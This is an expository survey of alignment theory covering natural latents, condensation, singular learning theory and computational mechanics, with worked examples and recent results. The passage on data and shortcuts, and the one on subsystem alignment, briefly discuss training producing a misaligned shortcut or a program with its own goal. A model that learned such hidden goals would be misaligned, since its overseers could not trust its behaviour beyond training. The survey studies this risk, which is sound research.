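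A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, in that every other such variable determines it, and the largest redundant variable, in that it determines all the others. Wentworth and Lorell think this could explain why different minds end up with the same concepts. A system that can pass little information between its parts has a reason to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and a system that must cope with missing inputs has a reason to track what many inputs share. Wentworth and Lorell expect this convergence but don't prove it.

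### The biased coin

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more. It measures errors in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is zero when the observables are exactly independent given the mediating latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the redundant latent that remains after seeing one of the observables. With two observables, the uncertainty that remains about the redundant latent, given the mediating one, is at most

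ε_med + 2 × ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

1. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly and ε_med is 0.
2. The first batch determines its own median. The second batch predicts the first batch's median almost perfectly, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain, so ε_red is 0.058.
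3. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

The 0.058 comes from a computer calculation, but a rough estimate gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That is 6% of the possible range, and the uncertainty within it is roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

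The bound is loose, since a normal approximation puts the true uncertainty at about 0.04 bits. But even 0.12 bits is small compared with the one bit of uncertainty about the median before anyone flips the coin.

The proven bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observables. The theory gives useful bounds only if someone divides the data sensibly.

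### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about everything else. This condition is demanding for alignment because an AI system more capable than people will presumably predict many things better than they do, and the theorem does not cover concepts in those areas. The agents must also divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, which already requires some shared concepts. Finally, Bob's latent must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, while a real agent might leave part of it unexplained.

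The theorem doesn't supply a translation, even when one exists. Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's, and the function that extracts hers from his could be very hard to find or compute. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

They apply the theorem to scientific theories. This is the application closest to MIRI's diamond problem. General relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity where Newton's predictions were right, but it isn't obvious which Newtonian concepts should survive. Suppose an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them. If the old theory's concept was a natural latent over those parts, the new theory must still determine that concept's value. In the same way, if "diamond" were a natural latent over suitable parts of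 the world, an agent could change its theory of physics and still identify diamond.

This is at best a partial solution to the ontology problem. It covers only changes of theory that preserve the relevant predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell don't show that diamond is a natural latent, let alone anything people care about more.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Natural latents are part of a broader project on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that an environment favours certain concepts, so that very different minds in it will tend to arrive at the same ones. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates this with a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about how they are moving. Before long, the only useful information is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is true for a human, an alien or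 a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer.

Wentworth wants to use such concepts to align AI systems. His plan is to resolve the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to understand a system's internal concepts, pick one that would make a good target, and redirect the system's search for plans towards it. He works mainly on abstraction because he thinks most other plans also get stuck there. He thinks unresolved questions about abstraction are holding up work on other problems, including "deconfusion around embedded agency", the subject Demski and Garrabrant named.

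This is good evidence of a problem link to MIRI. An agent smaller than its world has to rely on summaries, and the theory of natural latents describes which summaries are worth having. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (Wentworth, 2024) also mentions work on corrigibility, on a version of the second law of thermodynamics for embedded agents, and on natural latents for agents that use Solomonoff induction. MIRI's topic of realistic world-models started from Solomonoff induction. These remarks explain why Wentworth thinks the work matters, but they don't establish that MIRI's writings first led him to it, and *Natural Latents* cites no MIRI work.

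Wentworth is not known to have held a post at MIRI or received a grant from it. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the natural latents paper. He has had contact with MIRI's researchers, at least as a fellow speaker at ILIAD, and Duleba went from MIRI to study with him in 2026. But the main theorem was already in print by then, so her move is not evidence of where it came from.

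### The image editor and the fluid simulator

Lorell was working with Wentworth by late 2023, and a year later Wentworth estimated that the collaboration had made him about three times as productive. Natural latents had just solved what he considered the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation. The two then spent three or four months trying to turn the theory into a product, an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents matched human concepts, a user could move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture.

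They took the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping to learn something even if the editor failed. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth calls the project "a pretty major mistake". He had been about as successful in an earlier experiment with a small network for handwritten digits, but by 2024 he had a much more ambitious goal.

They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. In existing multi-scale simulations, a person has to choose which summary statistics to pass from one scale to the next. Wentworth thought that if the theory could be used to find those statistics automatically, it could make every current fluid simulator obsolete. The project had produced nothing notable when he reported on it at the end of 2024.

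These attempts are weak evidence against the theory, since a hurried implementation can fail for many reasons. But the theory still lacks a practical success. Wentworth had wanted a product because users' reactions would show where the theory needed work. By then he had largely given up hope that alignment would soon become a mature field with a shared framework, and he expected to do more of the work himself.

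In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell moved their main effort from natural latents to finding what Wentworth calls the "next foothold". He sees two ways to look for it. One is to study physical systems. Natural latents indicate which information has to travel from one part of a system to another, but they don't determine how to represent it or which laws relate the summaries. For example, they might identify the voltages and currents in a circuit without giving the equations that connect them. The other way is to study how trained networks come to represent patterns in the world. Wentworth considers this much less well understood, and he expects singular learning theory, or something like it, to be a necessary tool.

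One of several objections from readers of the 2025 update was that "love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI system with a different design might never form those concepts, however well it understood the physical world. Another reader replied that a system with a humanlike design would be more likely to have the right concepts, but that this wouldn't make them easier to point to. The reply is fair, but no one can point to a concept the system lacks, so the objection still applies to any value that isn't a natural abstraction.

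Wentworth also asks why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether natural abstractions always take this form. A reader suggested that people draw them this way because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Chemists run a simulation to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because a diagram would need far too many arrows. If that is right, the popularity of such diagrams reflects the limits of human minds and is a poor guide to the structure of the world.

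Two critics thought the theory generalised from too few examples. In their view, it lumps together things that a theory of concepts should separate, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". They also thought a full account would need many ideas.

One of these critics also doubted that anyone could redirect a mind's search for plans. The critic argued that a small edit to a person's brain would hardly make them devote their life to the Riemann hypothesis, because their other interests and habits would pull them back. Another reader answered that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, so the ability to plan must be somewhat separate from the goals themselves. The critic accepted this for a ten-minute task but remained doubtful about one lasting fifty years. These objections concern whether natural latents cover the concepts that alignment needs,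 and what anyone could do with those concepts once found, rather than the theorem itself.

### Condensation

Claude Shannon's information theory is about how briefly one can describe data on average when the reader will need all of it. Very short descriptions tend to be unreadable, as with a compressed file, which usually has to be unpacked before use. Eisenstat's manuscript *Condensation: a theory of concepts* is about how to organise a description so that readers can answer particular questions without reading all of it.

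In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk answers them from a library of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The library's organisation is judged only by how little text the clerk has to fetch. Suppose that fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice when a visitor asks about both. Organising the library well therefore means finding what different answers have in common.

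In the formal theory, the answers are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the "givens". The notebooks are latent variables. For any group S of givens, there may be a latent Y_S that is relevant to exactly those givens, and the latents relevant to a given must together determine it. Let Q be a set of questions. The conditioned score of Q is

score(Q) = the sum of H(Y_S | all latents above Y_S), over every S that overlaps Q

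Here H is entropy, the average amount of information in bits. The latents "above" Y_S are those relevant to everything in S and to something else. The formula conditions on them because the clerk always fetches the broader notebooks along with the narrower ones, so the narrower ones don't need to repeat what the broader ones contain.

The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers. If it equals that entropy for every Q, the condensation is perfect.

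Kirchner's example of a text about animals or tools shows how the score works. A three-word text has one bit of information about the topic and one more bit about each word. The topic can go in a notebook for all three words, in a notebook for only the second and third, or in no separate notebook.

| Words asked about | Least possible cost | No shared notebook | Topic shared by all three words | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only |
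|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The arrangement that shares the topic among all three words is a perfect condensation. Under the other arrangements, the clerk sometimes fetches the topic more than once and so retrieves more information than necessary.

Suppose two people each find a perfect condensation of the same givens. Eisenstat's main theorem shows that any latent in one, together with all the latents above it, determines the corresponding bundle in the other, and vice versa. In the example, anyone who organises the three words perfectly will find something equivalent to the topic. When the condensations are only nearly perfect, information may leak into neighbouring latents, so a more general theorem compares each bundle with a somewhat larger one and bounds the error.

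### How the theories are related

Gillen and Chiang (2026) worked out the mathematical connection in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, as part of the PIBBSS × Iliad research residency. They build a condensation from any natural latent by making the latent relevant to all the observables and giving each observable a private latent that stores the observable itself. If the natural latent is exact, the condensation is perfect. Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other then follows as a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

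The result in the other direction is generally weaker. From a condensation, one can construct a variable that satisfies mediation for any group of observables, but recovering it may take all of the observables except one. The variable is a natural latent in the usual sense only if nearly everything that some of the observables in the group share is common to all of them.

Condensation is therefore the more general theory. A natural latent is a single variable, but a condensation can describe a hierarchy of latents. In Gillen and Chiang's main example, 36 points fall into four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has separate latents for each group's centre, each cluster's centre and the clusters' shared shape. It also keeps the noise specific to each point, which Demski believes natural latents leave out.

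Eisenstat's philosophical aims also differ from Wentworth's. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers natural latents too objective because they suggest there is one correct way to represent the world. He would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming those concepts are the right ones. Demski notes that the mathematics does not yet reflect this aim, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from differences in how people encode them.

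Both theories are also limited by the agreement they assume. Two people can compare condensations only if they start with the same givens and probabilities, much as Alice and Bob must agree about their observables in the natural latents theory. Choosing the givens already imposes some concepts on the world.

Condensation is connected to MIRI through Eisenstat and through a shared problem, which is how concepts survive a change of ontology. But its mathematics comes from Shannon's information theory, and neither Demski's review nor Gillen and Chiang's summary uses Löb's theorem or logical induction. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an outside survey, groups Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat under one agenda with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers. It also lists a work by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four others on causality between levels of abstraction, so at least two of MIRI's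 theorists have studied this subject.

### Difficulties and a first trial

Perfect condensation is often impossible. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and a third variable records whether the coins match. Any two of these three facts are independent, so no pair shares information that could go in a common notebook. If each fact has its own notebook, a visitor who asks about all three must read three bits, even though two would be enough because any two of the facts determine the third. Here, no arrangement of notebooks minimizes the number of bits read for every set of questions.

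Another of Demski's reservations is that the theory counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of computing with it, as many theories of ideal reasoning do. He also finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial. If the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, the best library would have a compressed answer for every question and no shared notebooks. Shared notebooks would become worthwhile again if the theory also counted storage space, and he suggests that a theory of this trade-off might resemble condensation.

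In a perfect condensation, every given must reveal all the latents relevant to it. Real data seldom allow this. For instance, one point in a cluster gives only a rough idea of the cluster's centre. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement, "almost perfect condensation", in which a latent only has to be recoverable from a large enough number of givens. Suppose there are several dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two of them. The bias of a die can be recovered from many sums but not from one. Two such condensations will match latent for latent if the groups of givens to which the latents are relevant differ enough from one another.

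That last condition is hard to meet in ordinary scenes. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall position and another the shape of a branch. The tree's position must then be recoverable from a sample of points that misses the branch. This works if the tree is much larger than the branch, but many objects have important features at every scale in between.

A random walk has a similar problem. Someone can summarise it by repeatedly dividing its time span into smaller intervals and recording the walk's position at each cut. Two people who choose different cuts won't have matching latents. At most, one can expect a few of one person's latents to nearly determine each of the other's, which is much weaker than a one-to-one translation.

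Kirchner tried the score on small language models. The score doesn't provide a way to find good latents, so he took candidates from three existing methods. A sparse autoencoder picks out features that are active only occasionally, principal component analysis finds the directions in which a network's activity varies most, and random directions served as a control. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, the sparse autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing each item separately and the ideal score. It also did better than the other methods on the openings of children's stories.

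Principal component analysis performed best when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. With only four yes-or-no features, the sparse autoencoder used each one for a single word, while principal component analysis divided the words into broad groups, which conveyed more about all of them. For random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to having used word positions as the givens, since a word's position in a random passage has little to do with its meaning.

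The trial shows that researchers can compute the score and use it to compare methods. Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem, the part that bears on translation between minds. He suggests testing it by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their main concepts match.

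## Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how Bayesian learners behave when many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe has been developing it for more than twenty years, with students and collaborators mostly in Japan. In 2023 it became a programme in alignment research, where it has so far mainly been used to study trained neural networks. Watanabe built the theory from statistics and algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, so any continuity with MIRI has to come from shared researchers or shared research problems.

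### Parameters that make no difference

Classical statistics usually assumes that changing a model's parameters changes its predictions. For example, changing the slope of a straight line changes what the line predicts, so a Bayesian's beliefs about the slope settle into a narrow bell curve around the best value as data accumulate.

Neural networks violate this assumption. Many contain units called ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change what the network computes.

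Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, calls such symmetries "boring" in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He is more interested in freedom that differs from one solution to another. One solution may require particular values for ten parameters, while another requires them for only eight and leaves the other two free. Watanabe's learning coefficient measures this difference.

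### The learning coefficient

Suppose a network's loss, or average error, is at a minimum for some setting of its parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around that setting where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. In some cases there is also a logarithmic factor.

With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2. The curve w⁴ is flatter at the bottom, so the range of w that gives a loss close to the minimum is ten times as wide.

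| Loss near the minimum | Number of parameters | Size of the region with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | 2 | πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | Proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 2 | Proportional to ε^(1/2) × log(1/ε) | 1/2 |

If the loss is (u + v)², it depends only on the sum of u and v, so λ is the same as for one parameter. Levine uses the example of the loss u²v², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. Its minima form a cross, and the logarithm comes from the point where the two lines meet.

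When the loss is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, so the solution that needs ten parameters has a λ of 5 and the one that needs eight has a λ of 4. More complicated losses require a technique from algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. According to Murfet, working out λ for even one model used to take a lot of work.

### What a Bayesian learner prefers

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a formula of Watanabe's for the total weight Z(u) that such a learner gives to the region around a local minimum u. If L(u) is the average loss at u on n samples, then, leaving out smaller terms,

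−log Z(u) ≈ n × L(u) + λ(u) × log n

The left side is the region's free energy, and the learner favours regions where it is low. The first term on the right penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows much faster than log n, the learner may settle on a simple, inaccurate solution while data are scarce and switch to a more accurate one later.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 5. After 1,000 samples, the poorer fit adds 10 to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts about 35, so the learner strongly favors it. After 10,000 samples, the poorer fit adds 100 and the lower λ subtracts only about 46. The learner switches to the complex solution at around 4,200 samples. SLT researchers call such a sudden shift a phase transition.

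If two solutions fit the data equally well, there is no switch, and the odds in favour of the simpler one grow roughly in proportion to n raised to the power of the difference in λ. With a difference of 5, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by 100,000. A low λ also helps with prediction. Watanabe proved that if some parameter setting matches the truth exactly, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n.

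"Simple" means something different here than in Solomonoff's theory of induction, which favours short programs. Murfet and his student Will Troiani studied Bayesian learning of programs and found that it can also favour programs that still work when something goes slightly wrong. Short instructions are of little use if they can't be followed reliably. Murfet concludes that it is "simply wrong" to treat the Bayesian preference as roughly a preference for short descriptions. This weakens one step in some earlier arguments about which goals training will produce, including ones by Evan Hubinger, formerly of MIRI. Murfet thinks the worry behind those arguments may still be justified.

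### How the theory reached alignment

Murfet spent decades on algebraic geometry and related subjects before turning to machine learning. He became seriously interested after DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go and a 2017 paper showed that networks improve predictably with more data. When he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics and put it away, but later came back to it.

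Murfet was already studying singular learning theory with a few students when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask what it could contribute to alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. One reason was that the alignment research he could readily follow as a mathematician seemed far removed from statistical learning theory. That research included work by Garrabrant, one of MIRI's main theorists, and Kosoy, a researcher MIRI had funded.

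Murfet changed his mind as he read more about alignment and came to expect rapid progress in AI. By mid-2023 he had outlined an analogy with developmental biology, in which researchers would learn about a network's internal structure by watching it form during training. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students turned this into a research agenda called developmental interpretability.

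Timaeus, the organisation set up to pursue the agenda, began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. MIRI closed its agent foundations team during the same period.

When Timaeus announced its core team, it named Murfet as research director and Hoogland as executive director. Hoogland had studied theoretical physics and co-founded a health-technology company. Van Wingerden, who managed operations and finances, had also studied physics and been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. His emails to Murfet show that he was interested in alignment before Timaeus existed, but they don't establish that he had worked on MIRI's problems.

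None of the four is known to have worked for MIRI. The closest connection is that Hoogland had taken part in MATS under Hubinger. Hubinger may have influenced the problems Hoogland cared about, but Murfet brought the mathematics to alignment, and Timaeus was well established before either of them spoke at ILIAD.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a modern language model. Researchers instead start from the trained parameters and take many small, partly random steps that favour low loss. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

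estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

With 10,000 samples and an average rise in loss of 0.02, the estimate is about 22. A network in a steep, narrow valley gets a higher estimate than one in a broad valley.

Murfet was at first extremely pessimistic about using such a method on large networks. It did better than he expected on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact values. The estimates were relatively accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. But deep linear networks lack some of the freedom that ordinary networks have, and Murfet says there is "basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models. He trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

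### Stages of training

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Murfet and four co-authors relied on such changes. They estimated λ throughout the training of small language models with about 3 million parameters. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Training fell into four or five stages that were mostly not visible in the loss curve.

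The stages corresponded to patterns in the text. The networks first learned which words tend to follow others, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a sequence by copying what had followed the same words earlier in the passage. By the time of the interview, Murfet also had preliminary results from GPT-2 Small, which he says has 160 million parameters, and its stages looked similar.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the loss curve did show the stages a little. Murfet agreed, but said that without the other results, finding them there would feel like reading tea leaves.

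He doesn't expect a very large network to show sharp stages as a whole, because it learns many things at once. While one part is between stages, another may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. He and his colleagues therefore developed a version of λ for individual parts of a network. They vary only the weights in one part, such as an attention head, which moves information between words. In small transformers, they found that heads developed distinct roles, such as copying earlier sequences or matching brackets. Some heads specialised in code and others in ordinary language.

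### From 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters

*Spectroscopy at Scale*, by Murfet, Andrew Gordon and nine co-authors, studies a much larger network. Timaeus published it in April 2026. The network, Pythia-1.4B, is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, from a family whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. According to Levine, methods related to estimating λ identified tens of thousands of candidate structures inside the model.

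In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Murfet and colleagues applied the approach to Pythia-14M, a model a hundredth of the size. Physicists use spectroscopy to learn what something is made of from how it responds to a disturbance. Here, the disturbance is a small change in the training data that gives extra weight to one word in one context. The researchers sampled parameter settings near the trained ones to estimate how each component of the network responds, then grouped the words and contexts that produced similar responses.

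They found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. Some corresponded to general features of language, such as prepositions and the ends of sentences, and others to HTML tags or Python syntax. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a label for each cluster, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. They also looked closely at 30 randomly chosen clusters. In most of these, one theme described more than 90% of the examples.

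These results suggest that the network handles related words in similar ways, but they don't show how it computes its response to any of them. Likewise, the tens of thousands of structures in Pythia-1.4B are "candidates" because a recognisable theme doesn't prove that there is a mechanism behind it.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out a stricter test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They examined how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets. They first identified the components responsible by changing or removing their outputs and seeing how the predictions changed. They then compared these results with the geometry of the loss for 144 components at 154 points in training. Although the task is simple, Pythia-1B's accuracy on closing brackets reaches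 only 59.5% with four types of bracket.

When a component became more important to the predictions, the loss around its parameters tended to become steeper. The median partial rank correlation between the two changes was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but much of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. The measure of steepness was the trace of the Fisher information, which statisticians can calculate without SLT. The result supports the idea that a network's function is related to the shape of its loss, but is weaker evidence that λ adds anything to older measures.

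Ji and colleagues also criticise the usual way of estimating λ in models of this size. With standard settings, the random steps change each weight by several times its own magnitude, which alters the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to prevent this produce samples that contain no information about the loss. The criticism is serious because λ describes what happens very close to the trained parameters. Timaeus had reported in 2025 that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements for large models, but consistent measurements can all share the same error.

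### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The main objection to applying SLT to neural networks is that Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Bayesian learning weights every parameter setting at once, but gradient descent follows one path toward lower loss and may never come near the setting that Bayesian learning would favor. Murfet accepts that no rigorous argument yet connects the two.

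Levine lists this connection as an open problem even for deep linear networks. Their training tends to pause near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. The learning coefficient is defined for minima, so mathematicians would first have to decide what should replace it at saddle points.

The best reply so far is a 2025 experiment in which Liam Carroll, Hoogland and two co-authors trained small transformers on regression problems, where the network must infer a rule from a few examples. Networks that saw few different problems memorised them, while networks that saw many learned a general method. With an intermediate number, they approached the general method first and later moved towards memorisation. The general method had a lower estimated λ, but memorisation fitted the training problems better. The free-energy formula predicts this order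 for a Bayesian learner as data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take the result as a sign that the same trade-off occurs in deep learning.

Murfet also argues that λ is meaningful apart from Bayesian learning, since it describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights. If λ keeps matching structures that researchers find by other means, he expects the missing proof to seem "a little bit academic". This is a good defence of λ as a measuring instrument, but it doesn't help predict which solution gradient descent will reach, and the theory's main argument about alignment requires that prediction.

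### Data, shortcuts and subsystem alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make that argument in their position paper. Developers try to align a model mostly by choosing what it learns from, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings of its responses. These data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers differently, so tests that resemble the training data may not reveal the difference.

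Aligned behaviour may depend on many rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, while a shortcut that usually gives the same answers could be much simpler. Under the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner can favour the shortcut until it has enough data, even if the aligned solution fits the data best. If both fit equally well, more data of the same kind will strengthen the preference for the simpler one.

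The argument shows that this could happen, but not that it is likely. No one has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same advanced system, and the aligned version might be simpler.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the view that developers can manage without such a theory, as they largely have so far. They compare AI to the steam engine, which engineers first developed by trial and error. As engines reached higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents followed, and engineers needed to understand thermodynamics to run them safely. The comparison is a fair reason to want a theory of how networks generalise, but it can't show that SLT will be the one that works.

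The paper's question is closely related to the problem of subsystem alignment in *Embedded Agency*. Training a network is a search that might find a program with its own goal, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to know which features of the data lead the search to such a program. They cite a 2019 paper on the problem by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others.

Murfet draws on MIRI's thinking more directly. He takes what he considers the core technical problem of alignment from a blog post by Soares, who argued that an AI system's capabilities may generalise further than its alignment. In Murfet's version, training may embed patterns such as arithmetic deeply in a network because they help explain much of the data. Good behaviour that developers add later may be shallower and more likely to fail when circumstances change. Researchers might eventually use SLT to measure which structures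 are deep and which are fragile, although Murfet describes this as an optimistic story without much support yet.

This is a problem link, but only to one part of MIRI's programme. Soares published his post around 2022, long after the 2014 agenda, and its argument doesn't depend on any theorem from agent foundations. SLT also has little bearing on logical uncertainty, because its Bayesian learner updates perfectly on the data, however much computation that takes. The theory doesn't address self-trust or tiling either, because the learner doesn't build successors or judge its own future reasoning.

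The standard form of Watanabe's theorem assumes realizability, which infra-Bayesianism is designed to avoid. The theorem also treats the data as independent samples from a fixed source. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as a further challenge because an agent's actions influence the data it learns from. A version of SLT for such agents would have to account for a learner that is part of the process it is learning about, which is much closer to the situation in *Embedded Agency*.

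## Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics concerns what any solution must contain to predict well, whereas singular learning theory concerns which solution a network reaches during training. The field grew out of chaos theory, where a system may be predictable only a short way ahead even when its equations of motion are exact. James Crutchfield and Karl Young published an early version in 1989, eleven years before MIRI was founded.

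### Predictive states

The usual model of a data source is a hidden Markov model. The source is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit". Suppose an observer knows the pattern but not where in it the sequence began. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer can work out that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the next bit could equally well be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but the bit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. An observer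 who stored only the probabilities for the next bit would therefore lose information needed to predict the one after it.

Computational mechanics treats two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. Each group of equivalent pasts is a predictive state. To predict the future as well as possible, an observer must remember which predictive state the past belongs to, but nothing else about it. In Filan's AXRP interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Riechers, one of the physicists who brought the theory to neural networks, cites a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield. It implies that a system can predict the next symbol as well as possible only if it can predict the whole future as well as possible. That made the theory relevant to language models, which are first trained to predict the next word or fragment of a word.

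### Updating a belief

The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Suppose a dealer has a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After each flip, there is a 10% chance that the dealer swaps coins. The observer knows these rules but can't see which coin is in use, and starts by giving each coin a probability of 50%. The first flip lands heads.

1. The probability that the dealer was using the fair coin and got heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the biased coin it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
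2. The dealer may then swap. The probability of having seen heads and using the fair coin next is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.27. For the biased coin it is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.43.
3. These add up to 0.70, which was the total probability of heads. Dividing by 0.70 gives the new belief, which is 39% for the fair coin and 61% for the biased one.

In general, if η is the old belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while emitting the symbol x, then

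new belief = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

A second head would raise the probability of the biased coin to 69%. If the first flip had landed tails, that probability would have fallen to 23%. In a long run of heads, each flip raises it by a smaller amount, so the observer can reach infinitely many beliefs about a process with only two states. This happens because the current coin and how it landed don't determine which coin comes next. Predicting a process can therefore require far more memory than generating it.

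Each belief is a point on a line if there are two hidden states, or a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty if there are three. The points an observer can reach often form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### A fractal inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues looked for such a pattern inside a small transformer. They trained it to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C. The training data didn't include the hidden states. The researchers then recorded the 64 numbers that represented each input at the final layer. They could calculate the correct belief for every input, so they used linear regression to find the best map from the 64 numbers to the belief's three probabilities.

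The mapped points formed almost the same fractal as the correct beliefs. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error was roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A regression with 64 input variables might produce an impressive picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and the error hardly changed. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. They checked the network at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually as predictions improved.

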